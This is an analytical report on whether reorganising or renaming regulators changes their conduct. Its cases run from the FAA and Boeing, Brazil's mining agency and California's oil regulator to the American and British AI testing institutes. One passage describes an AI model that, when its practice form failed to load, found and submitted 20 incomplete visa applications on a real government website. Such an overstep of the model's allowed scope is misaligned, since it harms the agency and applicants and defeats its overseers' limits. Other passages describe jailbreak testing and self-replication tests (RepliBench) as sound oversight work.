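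In September 2020, after an 18-month investigation, the Democratic majority on the House transportation committee reported that Boeing had withheld important information about the software from the FAA and from pilots. It also found that some Boeing employees who were supposed to represent the FAA's interests had known about problems and hadn't reported them, and that FAA managers had overruled their own technical experts after Boeing objected. This happened more than 20 years after Congress had told the agency to put safety first.

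So removing the mandate to promote aviation didn't remove the industry's influence. All of Barkow's causes of capture remained, above all the FAA's dependence on Boeing for information. The FAA might have been even more lenient under the old mandate, but nothing in the committee's findings suggests that officials had looked to the statute for permission to be lenient. American accident statistics wouldn't have shown the problem either, because both aircraft belonged to foreign airlines.

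In December 2020, Congress gave the FAA more control over which Boeing employees could act on its behalf, banned managers from pressuring those employees, and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical software. The FAA had already stopped letting Boeing sign off individual 737 MAX aircraft in 2019.

These changes didn't fix the problems at Boeing's factory. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a nearly new 737 MAX in flight because workers hadn't put back the bolts that held it. Mike Whitaker, who then ran the FAA, admitted to Congress that its approach had been too hands-off and relied too much on audits of paperwork. The agency put more inspectors in the factory and limited Boeing to making 38 of the aircraft a month. It raised the limit to 42 in October 2025, shortly after it had begun to let Boeing sign off some aircraft again. The FAA was much stricter in 2024 than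 in 2018, though its structure stayed the same throughout.

### Brazil's new agency and the Brumadinho dam

Mines store their wet waste, called tailings, behind dams. On 5 November 2015 the Fundão dam in the Brazilian state of Minas Gerais collapsed and killed 19 people. The regulator was the National Department of Mineral Production, founded in 1934, which also granted mining rights. A 2016 audit by Brazil's Federal Court of Accounts found that the department lacked the staff and money to oversee dams properly.

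In 2017 the government decided to replace the department with a National Mining Agency, whose directors would have fixed terms and more independence. The agency opened on 5 December 2018. On 25 January 2019, 51 days later, a dam owned by the mining company Vale collapsed near Brumadinho, in the same state, and killed 270 people. Many of them were Vale workers eating lunch in a canteen below the dam.

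Almost all the important events came before the agency opened. Vale had bought the dam in 2001. The dam's builders had raised it in stages on top of the waste behind it, a cheap method also used at Fundão. In 2018 the German inspection company TÜV SÜD certified the dam as stable. Vale was paying TÜV SÜD, which the old department's rules allowed. The department had introduced a better register of dams in 2017, but companies supplied most of the information in it. The new agency took over this register and the department's staff, only a few dozen of whom could inspect dams.

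In its first weeks, the agency could have ordered emergency checks of every dam built like Fundão, but that was a lot to expect of a new office, and its predecessor had had three years to do it. The agency later concluded that Vale had failed to report warning signs at the dam in 2018, and that reporting them could have led officials to act. That may well be true, but the agency had an interest in saying so, and a regulator that relies on companies to report their own problems has to expect that some won't.

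The agency's conduct after the disaster is a fairer test. In February 2019 it banned dams of this type and told companies to dismantle existing ones. That spring it stopped more than 50 dams from taking in waste because their owners couldn't show that they were stable. Any regulator might have made these firm decisions a few weeks after 270 deaths. The agency soon gave companies more time to dismantle the dams. Congress set a new deadline of February 2022, but many companies missed that too and negotiated further extensions.

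Later audits by the Court of Accounts suggest that the agency was short of money, like the predecessor whose staff it took over. By law it should receive 7% of the royalties that mining companies pay, but the government has regularly given it less. Many of its posts have been vacant. Hood's theory that politicians create separate bodies to take the blame predicts this combination of more responsibility and too little money, though chronic shortages in the Brazilian civil service could produce it without any such intent.

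### Why second disasters distort the evidence

Case histories are a biased sample, since a reorganised regulator is more likely to attract researchers if something goes badly wrong again. Brazil's mining agency became known around the world when the Brumadinho dam collapsed in the agency's second month. If the dam had held for another ten years, few people outside Brazil would have heard of the agency, and nobody would cite it as a failed reorganisation. The American coal and aviation regulators also became famous for disasters that followed a reform.

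Studying only the regulators whose industries had another disaster can hide the benefits of reorganisation. Suppose governments reorganise 40 regulators. The change improves 20 of them, halving the chance of another disaster in each of their industries over the next 20 years from 20% to 10%. The other 20 don't improve, and the chance in their industries stays at 20%. On average, there will be two disasters in the first group and four in the second. Someone who studies only those six regulators will see six failures, even though two of the regulators had improved. Most of the evidence for the improvement lies with the 34 regulators that had no disaster.

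The bias affects what people know about both accidents and oversight. MSHA's policy requires an internal review of its enforcement at a mine after an accident that kills three or more people. If inspectors had missed the same problems with roof supports and coal dust at a mine that never exploded, nobody would have interviewed 88 employees about it. Poor inspection may be less closely tied to disasters than it looks, because investigators seldom look as hard at mines where nothing happened.

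The verdict on a reorganisation also depends on how long people wait before judging it. The second disaster came after 51 days in Brazil, about three years for MESA and 22 years for the FAA. Almost every dangerous industry will eventually have another serious accident, which lets critics say that the reorganisation failed. It makes little sense to judge a regulator by an accident that comes decades after a reform, when most of the people involved have retired.

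Regulators without recent disasters do sometimes become famous, which creates the opposite bias. The American presidential commission that investigated the Gulf oil spill held up Britain and Norway as examples to learn from. Britain's regulator owed its good reputation partly to more than 20 years without another disaster like Piper Alpha, and some of that may have been luck.

A fairer study would list every regulator that a group of countries reorganised in a given period, before anyone knew how each reorganisation would turn out. It would follow them all for the same number of years, along with similar regulators that were not reorganised. Researchers would have to compare routine inspections and penalties, because most of the regulators would have no disaster to investigate. Regular audits would help, particularly if auditors chose agencies on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the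 next accident.

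## Changes of name alone

No published study appears to isolate the effect of changing only a public regulator's name, and such cases are rare. Businesses change their names far more often, and research on them shows that a new name can attract customers even when what they buy has not improved. A new name is less likely to impress a regulated company, which still deals with the same inspectors. California and Norway have each renamed an oil regulator since 2020, but there is no good evidence that the new name changed how either regulates.

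### Plumbers with a record of complaints

The economist Ryan McDevitt studied plumbing firms, whose customers often know little about them except the name. In *Names and Reputations* (2011), he found that a firm whose record of complaints was one standard deviation above the average was 133% more likely to change its name, or about 2.3 times as likely as an ordinary firm. Firms with a long track record were less likely to change their names.

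McDevitt then looked at firms that choose a name to get to the top of the phone book, such as A-AAAA Sewer & Drains. According to *"A" Business by Any Other Name* (2014), firms whose names began with A or a number received about five times as many complaints as other firms and charged more.

McDevitt's 2011 draft of the same paper covers 2,293 firms in Illinois and three years of consumer complaints to the Better Business Bureau. The 295 firms with such names averaged 1.34 complaints each, compared with 0.25 for the rest. They still had 3.4 times as many after McDevitt allowed for size, age, advertising and location. Firms that traded under several names at once had about 4.6 times as many complaints as firms with one name, after similar adjustments. But most firms had no complaints, so a small number of bad ones account for much of these gaps.

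Names beginning with A are informative because they put off the best customers. Any plumber could have afforded one, since registering a name in Chicago's county required only $50 and a public notice. But in McDevitt's model, people who call the first number in the book tend to have one small job, while a landlord with many leaking pipes will search for longer. A good plumber therefore avoids the name to win the landlord's repeat business, which a bad plumber would lose anyway.

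A regulator that changes its name doesn't lose any customers, so its new name isn't an informative signal of reform.

### What a company's new name foreshadows

*What's in a name?* (Wu, 2010) found that companies tend to adopt a radically different name to get away from a poor reputation, and to make a smaller change, such as dropping the name of a product, when their business becomes broader or narrower. Major internal upheaval followed most changes of name but not the radical ones, so the companies with the most to put right seem to have reorganised least.

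In a follow-up, *Brand Reputation and the Cost of Capital* (2011), Wu compared 193 radical changes with 697 cases in which a company took the name of one of its own well-known brands. Companies that adopted a brand became more profitable, invested more and could raise money more cheaply. Those with radical new names, the kind a disgraced regulator usually gets, invested less, and their cost of raising money from shareholders didn't change. Wu's explanation is that a company can damage a respected brand by performing badly, but a brand-new name has no reputation to lose.

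Some audiences respond to a new name even when it reflects no real change. Cooper, Gulen and Rau (2005), in *Changing Names with Style*, studied mutual funds that renamed themselves after a fashionable style of investing. Over the following year these funds attracted 28% more new money than otherwise expected, but their returns didn't improve. The increase was about the same whether or not a fund had bought the investments its new name implied. But *Reputational damage and name changes*, a study of American financial firms, found that investors reacted badly when a firm with a tarnished reputation announced a new name.

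A study of American banks with German names comes closest to isolating the effect of a name. These names became a liability when the United States entered the First World War in 1917, for reasons unrelated to how the banks were run. In *Banking on a Corporate Rebrand*, Mitchener, Jaremski and Rieder (2026) found that banks that kept their German names lost assets, deposits and market share relative to other banks. Banks that took a neutral name avoided 75% to 85% of the damage, and those that took a patriotic one avoided all of it. Few banks kept their old names, and those few may have been unusual in other ways, which weakens the comparison.

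A new name could solve these banks' problem because the old name was all that was wrong, whereas a regulator that missed warnings before a disaster has a problem with its conduct.

### Why a regulated company reacts differently

A plumber gains from a new name because customers can choose among plumbers and may not know that two names belong to the same firm. With a typical regulator, an oil company can't take its application to a rival, and its managers know who is behind the new name because the same inspector still visits. If the inspector has always overlooked small leaks, the managers will expect that to continue until the inspector acts on one.

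A regulator's new name is more likely to influence people who rarely deal with it, such as voters, journalists and most politicians. This could do harm if they believe the regulator has reformed and so put less pressure on it, even though its work hasn't changed.

### California's oil regulator

California's Division of Oil, Gas, and Geothermal Resources dated from 1915, when its work centred on developing and producing oil. On 1 January 2020 it became the California Geologic Energy Management Division (CalGEM), according to the California Department of Conservation's *California Oil & Gas Regulator Has New Name, Focus*. It remained part of that department.

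The new name followed a scandal. In 2019 campaigners reported that the division was approving more fracking permits and that some officials owned shares in oil companies. The Desert Sun, a local newspaper, also found that staff had used "dummy" project files to let wells go ahead without a full review. A legislative analysis quoted by Consumer Watchdog, one of the campaign groups, described concern that the division had put increasing production ahead of protecting groundwater, workers' safety and public health.

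The name was one of the last changes to take effect.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2019 | Governor Gavin Newsom dismissed the head of the division |
| October 2019 | Newsom signed the law on the new name and mission, and announced new leadership |
| November 2019 | Newsom's office requested an audit of permits for injection wells and fracking, and the state stopped approving new wells that use high-pressure steam |
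| January 2020 | The new name took effect |
| November 2020 | State auditors published their report |

The California Legislature's *AB 1057* (2019) renamed the division CalGEM and also covered civil penalties and the financial security that companies must provide against the cost of cleaning up wells. It gave the division a mission to protect public health, safety and the environment, though CalGEM says this is to be done while meeting the state's energy needs. In 1996, Congress similarly rewrote the American aviation regulator's goals without renaming it, and the regulator's treatment of companies changed little.

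### What the auditors found in California

The California Department of Finance's *Underground Injection Control and Well Stimulation Treatment Programs, Performance Audit* (2020) covers fracking and injection wells, which push water, steam or waste underground. According to CapRadio, the auditors found that the division had let 201 wells go ahead between April and October 2019 with no evidence of the required review. These approvals came before the renaming, so they can't show whether the new name helped.

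People also drew different conclusions from the same audit. KQED's *California's Oil and Gas Regulator Approved Hundreds of New Wells* reported numerous violations, including inadequate safety reviews. CalGEM's *Underground Injection Control Operations Report* quoted the auditors' finding that its permit processes "generally complied" with the law. Both accounts can be true, because a regulator can follow the rules in most cases and still approve 201 wells improperly.

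The new name didn't protect the regulator from criticism of its past, because its critics, unlike a plumber's customers, knew who had changed names. A Sierra Club campaigner told KQED that "for far too long" CalGEM had been a fox guarding the hen house. The name was less than eleven months old, so she was clearly describing the old division too.

The regulator did respond to the audit. The California Department of Conservation's *Corrective Action Plan* (2021), dated July, updates a plan first submitted that January. But the auditors had given the regulator specific faults to correct. According to the department's first plan, the Governor's Office had requested the audit on 19 November 2019, six weeks before the new name took effect.

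The department also barred staff from owning shares in the industry they regulate unless the director gives written permission. According to Consumer Watchdog, the policy applied throughout the department, including divisions that had kept their names, so the scandal explains it better than the new name does.

### Permits after the renaming

After the renaming, approvals of different kinds of wells moved in opposite directions. According to figures from campaigners against drilling in Daily Kos (2021), the regulator approved more than 1,700 permits for new wells in 2020, and approvals for new oil and gas production wells more than doubled. Without the number of applications, these figures don't show whether the regulator had become more lenient. But they make it unlikely that the new name and mission had made it stricter about every kind of well.

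Approvals of injection projects fell by roughly three-quarters after the renaming, from about 14 a year to between three and four. These rates are based on counts by Ellis (2026), a state legislator who wants faster approvals and was making a case against the regulator. Ellis counted 62 approvals since the start of 2017, only 21 of them since 2020, and another 59 projects still waiting. The figures don't show how much of the delay came from closer scrutiny and how much from poor management or incomplete applications.

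A new name or mission should have affected both kinds of permit alike. The difference fits Governor Newsom's instructions better, since the measures he announced in November 2019 targeted injection and fracking and left most ordinary drilling alone. Kern County, where companies produce most of California's oil, accused him in a lawsuit of imposing an unlawful moratorium on fracking and injection permits (Kern County, 2021). This was only an allegation, and the county had a financial interest in more drilling. But if it was right, Newsom could have achieved the same result under the old name.

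The evidence on enforcement is thinner. The state's best-known penalty of the period was the $2.7 million it sought from Chevron over a large spill of oil and water, which EHS Daily Advisor reported. The spill and the proposed penalty both came before the name change, so the old division could already seek a large fine once a spill had attracted enough attention.

The new mission may have mattered more for regulations than for permits. PSE Healthy Energy's *California Oil and Gas Rulemaking* (2024) describes how CalGEM, to fulfil its new mission, began writing rules to protect people who live near wells. Again, it began this work on Newsom's instruction. In 2022 the Legislature passed a separate law to keep new wells away from homes and schools, and the first regulations under it were approved only on 27 April 2026, according to CalGEM's *Geologic Energy Management Laws and Rulemaking*. Even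 with a mission to protect health, CalGEM needed a specific law and more than six years to get these rules in place. An oil industry campaign to overturn the law by referendum caused part of the delay.

### Norway's new name without a scandal

Norway's Petroleum Safety Authority became the Norwegian Ocean Industry Authority on 1 January 2024. It had already taken on safety duties for offshore wind, carbon storage and seabed minerals, so "petroleum" no longer described all its work. The separate directorate that manages Norway's oil resources also dropped "petroleum" from its name that day. In Wu's terms, this resembles a company adjusting its name because its business has become broader.

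Any effect of the name change should be easier to see here than in California, because the authority wasn't recovering from a recent disaster and its core work on oil and gas safety stayed largely the same. No published study seems to have compared its inspections, orders or penalties before and after 2024, but there is little reason to expect a difference, because oil companies still answer to the same people under much the same rules.

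In 2019, Norway's Auditor General criticised the authority for doing too little to make sure that companies corrected the faults it found. The authority promised firmer follow-up. It then had five years under its old name to change its practice, so any improvement in that time can't be due to the new name. Someone who compared only 2018 with 2025 could easily credit the new name with that improvement.

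### What a name can plausibly do

A regulator's name can affect what people expect it to do. The Railroad Commission of Texas regulates oil and gas and hasn't regulated railways since 2005. Texans elect its three members, and some voters probably don't know what the commission does. A clearer name might lead voters to ask candidates about oil wells, which could eventually change how the commission regulates. This would take years and depend on voters caring about the candidates' answers.

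A new name might attract some recruits and put off others. A petroleum engineer, for example, might suspect that an agency with "safety" in its name no longer values engineers. No study measures this for a renamed regulator, though researchers could fairly easily compare the number and background of applicants before and after the change with those at similar agencies that kept their names. Pay would have to stay the same, since a higher salary also attracts applicants.

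Politicians can use a name to announce their priorities, as the British government did in 2025 when it replaced "Safety" with "Security" in the name of its AI institute. Staff may respond to the new name, especially after several reorganisations. But they will usually have heard the same message from ministers directly, so even in these cases it is hard to tell what effect the name itself has.

Too much else changed when the US offshore regulator took its interim name to isolate the effect of the name. American state regulators would provide a better test, because dozens of them do similar work. Researchers could look for any that changed only their names and compare their inspections and penalties with those of regulators in other states over the same years.

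## The American and British AI testing institutes since they were renamed

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). Both institutes dropped the word "safety" from their names in 2025, after a policy shift rather than a disaster. The British institute continued to publish its findings. In June 2026 the White House reportedly told the American institute to stop publishing assessments of AI models, though the institute has released at least one since.

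Political control is the most likely cause of this difference, which the new names can't explain. A shortage of money may explain why the American institute does less, but not why it went quiet.

### What the institutes can and can't do

Both governments announced their institutes in November 2023, when Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. AI companies give the institutes access to their models, often before release. The institutes' staff check whether a model could help someone carry out a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. They also look for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. They report their findings to the company, which decides how to respond.

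Neither institute can force a company to hand over a model, delay a release or fix a fault. AI companies can refuse to take part in testing, whereas oil companies have to let inspectors onto their platforms. Because the institutes don't refuse approvals or impose penalties, any change since they were renamed has to be judged by how many models they test, what they publish and whether anyone acts on the results.

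In 2026 the Commerce Department, which includes the American institute, imposed export controls on Mythos and Fable, two models made by Anthropic, but the institute didn't make the decision. According to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the institute seems to have tested one of the models days before it went offline, but the results had little influence. The outcome depended mostly on a struggle among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

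### One American institute, three names

The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which develops measurement standards. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
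| August 2024 | OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models |
| June 2025 | The institute became CAISI |
| April 2026 | The White House removed CAISI's new director after four days |
| May 2026 | The Commerce Department announced testing agreements with Google, xAI and Microsoft, then deleted the announcement |
| June 2026 | Officials reportedly told CAISI to stop publishing assessments |
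| July 2026 | NIST published CAISI's assessment of a Chinese model |
| September 2026 | President Trump ordered agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" |
| November 2026 | The centre, by then called CAISSI, was reportedly answering informally to the White House |

The June 2025 change altered the mission as well as the name. The U.S. Department of Commerce described the new centre as "Pro-Innovation, Pro-Science" in the title of its *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*. The centre became the industry's main point of contact in government for testing and research. Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns on AI policy, saw the centre's focus on security flaws and model testing as a good sign and wanted Congress to give it more money and authority. More than a year later, the centre had the same appropriation and still couldn't compel a company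 to do anything.

The third name is closer to a pure renaming. It comes from the White House order *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence*, dated 29 September 2026, which requires federal agencies to use "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites and reports. According to the full text in the Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, the new term covers the same technologies as the existing legal definition of AI, at least until the president or Congress changes it. Agencies don't have to alter old documents.

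The order doesn't mention the testing centre, and NIST appears not to have announced the centre's new name separately. NIST posted a notice that it was updating its communications to use the new term "as directed", according to Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”*. By the day after the order, NIST had also retitled its main page on AI, now *Super intelligence* (2017). The page still linked to the "AI Risk Management Framework".

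The centre's tasks hardly changed when it got its third name. The first items listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* closely match the 2025 wording quoted by SSTI, a non-profit that follows science policy, except that "SI" replaces "AI". The centre still relies on voluntary agreements and concentrates on "demonstrable risks", such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

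The current list also gives the centre a mild dual mandate. It has to test American models and guard American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary" regulation by foreign governments. A published report on a dangerous American model could give those governments a reason to regulate it. The conflict is probably weaker than at the offshore oil regulator, because the centre earns no revenue from AI companies.

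Comparing the centre's work before and after September 2026 may not show what a new name does by itself. At about the same time, Trump set up a Super Intelligence Force to direct policy, and the White House asked the centre's officials to report to one of its offices. Any change in the centre's work could have come from these instead.

NIST also renamed a group of outside organisations that advises it. The AI Safety Institute Consortium began in 2024 with about 200 companies, universities and other members, and grew to about 280. In 2026 it became the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium, with a new scope and six task groups. The new name drops "Safety", but one task group covers risks and impacts and another covers chemical and biological security. According to FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*, NIST hadn't published records of the consortium's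 meetings, goals or achievements, so outsiders can't compare the renamed group with the old one.

### What the American centre has published

By May 2026 the centre had completed more than 40 evaluations but published only a few. Under its first name, it tested an Anthropic model and an OpenAI model jointly with the British institute before the models' release in late 2024, and published the results. The only model assessments that NIST and its later news pages list under the second name are of Chinese models, and two of them covered models from DeepSeek.

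The most recent assessment covers GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. Anyone can download the model and run it on their own computers. NIST's *CAISI Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) compares models on a scale where 400 extra points multiply the odds of solving a task by ten. If one model solves a task half the time (odds of 1 to 1), a model 400 points higher has odds of 10 to 1 and would solve it about 91% of the time.

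The centre found that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, and about as capable overall as an OpenAI model from the previous December. Its safeguards did not stop it from helping with cyberattacks, and they blocked fewer sensitive biological questions than the safeguards of the American models it was compared with. It seemed harder to jailbreak or hijack than other Chinese open-weight models, but someone who runs such a model on their own computers can get round its safeguards.

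This information is useful, and some of it was unwelcome for the United States because it put a free Chinese model only about six months behind an American one. But it couldn't embarrass American companies, which give the centre early access to their models. A published report on a serious fault in a new American model would be a better sign of independence.

The centre was under pressure to publish less before the reported stop. On 5 May 2026, the Commerce Department announced that Google, xAI and Microsoft would let the centre test new models before release. By the following Monday the announcement had disappeared from its website, according to Reuters' *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website* (2026). *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by the Hindustan Times, said White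 House officials had told the centre to remove the announcement while they finished an executive order. Neither account suggests that the companies withdrew from the agreements.

The Journal, citing unnamed people, reported that officials including Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, told the centre in June to stop publishing assessments while the government put the new order into effect. The same people said the centre was still testing models privately. Some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over testing.

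The assessment of GLM-5.2 came out on 17 July, about a month later. The stop may have been temporary, or officials may have made an exception for a Chinese model. Yet in August, members of Congress were asking why the reports had stopped. In November, Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) went further and reported that the centre had stopped publishing its research.

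NIST has published a paper under the centre's third name on preparing for accidents and attacks when companies train and test AI. Such advice helps companies, but it doesn't tell the public which models are dangerous. In late November, the July assessment was still the latest news on the centre's own page, so the centre had apparently stopped reporting on particular models while still publishing general guidance.

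### What the British institute has published

Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025. Three days earlier, Britain and the United States had declined to sign the declaration of an international AI summit in Paris. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said that the institute's work wouldn't change but that it would focus on serious risks with security implications. It would not work on bias or freedom of speech, and it would set up a team with the Home Office, the ministry responsible for policing, to study the use of AI in crime.

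This narrowed the institute's remit in much the same direction as the American change four months later. The institute nevertheless published a substantial amount of research under its new name:

- In April 2025 it released RepliBench, a set of tests of whether a model could copy itself onto other computers without permission. Models could do many of the separate steps, but the researchers didn't think they yet posed a credible threat of doing this by themselves.
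- In December 2025 its *Frontier AI Trends Report* drew on tests of more than 30 models since 2023. Models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, compared with roughly one time in ten in early 2024.
- The same report gave results on safeguards. The institute's experts had found a way round the safeguards of every system they tested, though it took them ten minutes with one model and more than seven hours with another released six months later.

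The British institute's findings also appear in the documents companies publish when they release a model. According to Transformer, the documents for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, all released in 2026, list several weaknesses that the British institute found and none that the American centre found.

This comparison makes the American centre look somewhat worse than it should. Companies write these documents and choose what to include, and the centre may have given them findings that the government wanted to keep private. Transformer's journalists may also favour stronger testing institutes, since its main funder, Coefficient Giving, supports work on AI safety. Still, only the British findings are public, and the American centre may not have any.

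The two institutes still work together. They have an agreement to share research and testing, and NIST's news page lists a joint exercise from when the American centre had its second name. The British institute could therefore publish findings that staff from both countries contributed to, which would make the American centre look less productive than it is.

### Why press reports disagree about the budgets

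Transformer reports that the British institute has almost six times the funding of the American centre, while the Associated Press puts the British budget at about eight times the American one. The two figures are closer than they seem because they count different American funds.

Congress gave the centre $10 million for the 2026 fiscal year, the same as in each of the previous two years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. The centre also got a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund, spread over two years. Transformer includes half of the loan:

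$10 million + ($10 million ÷ 2) = $15 million

"Almost six times" $15 million is a little under $90 million. The Associated Press counts only the $10 million from Congress, and eight times that is $80 million. Both reports therefore imply a British budget of roughly $80 million to $90 million a year. Rounding and exchange rate changes could explain the remaining difference.

The smaller American figure is better for most purposes, since a two-year loan isn't money the centre can count on. The smaller figure also shows that the appropriation stayed the same under the centre's first two names. Britain's funding advantage predates both name changes, because the government gave £100 million in 2023 to the taskforce that became the British institute.

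The British institute also has more than three times as many staff. If it has nearly six times the money, it can spend up to about twice as much per employee, on salaries, computing power or outside research. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, told Congress in July 2026 that the centre could use more resources. He said it was hard to hire experts who could easily earn more in industry.

### What best explains the difference

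Removing "safety" from the name can't be enough to explain why the American centre reportedly stopped publishing assessments, since Britain removed the word first and its institute kept publishing. The timing in the United States also counts against that explanation. The centre continued to publish assessments for about a year after it dropped the word, and the reported stop came more than three months before the order that led to its third name.

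The new names may still have reflected a policy that mattered. American officials who disliked the word "safety" may also have disliked published warnings about American products, though they could have restricted publication just as easily under the old name.

Funding explains only some of the gap in output. With a third of the staff, the centre will probably test fewer models and find fewer weaknesses. But its appropriation was $10 million both when it was publishing assessments and when it stopped, and the loan gave it 50% more money in the year it stopped. A staff shortage also wouldn't explain why an announcement that was already online was deleted.

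A vacant director's post is another possible cause. The White House removed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, four days after he started in April 2026. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST now also runs the centre. Temporary leaders may be reluctant to publish anything controversial. However, an interim director also took over the British institute in September 2025, and it still published its report on trends that December.

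Political control fits the dates best. Officials reportedly ordered the announcement removed in May and the assessments stopped in June. If the reports are right, those orders are enough to explain the centre's silence in June. The removal of Burns, which some officials linked to the administration's feud with Anthropic, may have made staff more cautious even without an instruction. The main weakness of this explanation is that most of the evidence comes from anonymous sources.

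The officials may have had good reasons for secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computer networks could help criminals or hostile governments. As models get better at this, more of the centre's results may be too dangerous to publish. The Journal reported that analysts expected less openness if security agencies took more control of testing.

A testing institute can focus on security and still publish its findings. The British institute put "security" in its name, has close links with the National Cyber Security Centre and took its interim director from GCHQ, Britain's communications intelligence agency. It still published its findings about jailbreaks, without telling readers how to repeat them. The American assessment of GLM-5.2 likewise described what the model's safeguards allowed without giving instructions.

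The American government has also withheld material that seems less sensitive than attack methods. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the White House hadn't released it. Publishing parts of the framework might help someone cheat on the tests, but keeping all of it secret prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are any good.

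Comparing two institutes can't settle how much each of these causes contributed, because the two governments differ in many other ways. But the British institute published regularly with a security focus, a temporary director and a name without "safety", so these don't necessarily prevent regular publication. The clearest differences between the institutes are their funding and their freedom to publish, and only the freedom to publish changed in the United States when the assessments stopped.

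### Whether closeness to the White House could help

Two former officials told the Associated Press anonymously that the White House had recently asked the centre's leaders to report informally to one of its offices. Critics fear that political appointees will soften or hide findings to please the industry. Others think the arrangement could make the centre more prominent and perhaps bring it more money.

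The argument for moving the centre closer to the president has some force. In the dispute over Mythos and Fable, the centre had technical knowledge but little say in the decision. Its director held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials, but the president's chief of staff and the treasury secretary had more influence over the result. The centre was inside NIST, which is further from politics, and its tests had little effect. They might have counted for more if the centre had been closer to the president.

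The British institute is close to the head of government and still publishes. Its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which gives its findings a route to the top of government. In the American case, the White House sent instructions to the testers, and those that have become public reduced what people could read.

Research by Wynen and colleagues also suggests that repeated reorganisation tends to make staff more attentive to political signals. The centre has had two new names in less than eighteen months and three leaders in 2026 alone. Even without being told to, its staff might avoid a test that could embarrass the White House.

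AI companies have mostly supported the centre. OpenAI asked the government to give the centre more resources and responsibilities, although it tests OpenAI's models. Companies may value the centre's expertise, or they may want testing done by a civilian body that can't delay a release rather than by security officials who might try to. They could have both motives, so OpenAI's support is weak evidence either that the centre is effective or that the industry has captured it.

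Supporters of the new arrangement could claim success if Congress or the White House gave the centre more money, or if a company delayed or changed a model after the centre found a fault. A published report criticising a major American model would be better evidence, because an institute under the industry's influence would be unlikely to release one. If the centre keeps its findings secret, outsiders will find it hard to tell how much influence it has.

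## New and proposed bodies to oversee frontier AI

Most of the bodies that oversee frontier AI are only a few years old, and some exist only in bills that may never pass. Of those described here, the EU's AI Office has the broadest powers. The US government still relies mostly on promises from companies. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, but if President Trump vetoed a bill to change this, they would need many Republican votes to override him.

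The history of older regulators suggests which features of these bodies will matter, but AI differs enough from coal or oil that some of the lessons don't apply.

### The EU's AI Office

The European Commission, the EU's executive, set up the AI Office in 2024 to help it enforce the AI Act, the EU's main law on artificial intelligence. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties under the Act since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2026. It can now demand information from a developer, test a model itself, and make the developer restrict the model or take it off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

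By December 2026 these powers were only four months old, and models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A lack of large fines so far would therefore be weak evidence that the office is lenient. A better early sign would be whether it tests models itself or relies on what developers send it.

The EU's AI Office belongs to a Commission department that also funds European AI and encourages businesses to use it. Japan's first nuclear safety agency was similarly part of the economy ministry, which promoted nuclear power. But most frontier developers are American, so the companies the office might fine are mostly not the ones its department promotes. Pressure to be lenient may come instead from the US government, whose own testing centre is meant to guard American technology against foreign regulation.

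### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026 to keep America ahead in AI. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, leads it with three other officials. They answer to Trump and his chief of staff, according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. The charter the Force adopted on 15 October gave it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle AI. The Force didn't discuss any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting, as Stan reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (2026).

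The Force's first case began when Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications on a real State Department website. Anthropic had meant the model to fill in a practice form, but the form failed to load and the model found the real one. According to *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026), the Force then told AI developers to disclose such incidents immediately. It put Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of technology, in charge of designing a way to report them.

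The Force is an advisory group and can't itself punish a company that fails to disclose an incident. Its charter reportedly includes the question of whether AI companies should be legally required to report breaches (Hindustan Times, *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*). In November, Michael told the Force about progress on national standards for reporting incidents. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* adds that companies had often disclosed incidents weeks or months late, in some cases only after independent researchers had discovered them. If companies start disclosing incidents sooner, the Force may have had an effect, though bad publicity could also be the cause.

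In September, six companies also promised to regulate themselves, signing a one-page accord at the White House that commits them to internal controls, outside audits and board reviews. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as voluntary. A careless company could sign as easily as a careful one, so by Spence's reasoning, signing is weak evidence that a company is careful.

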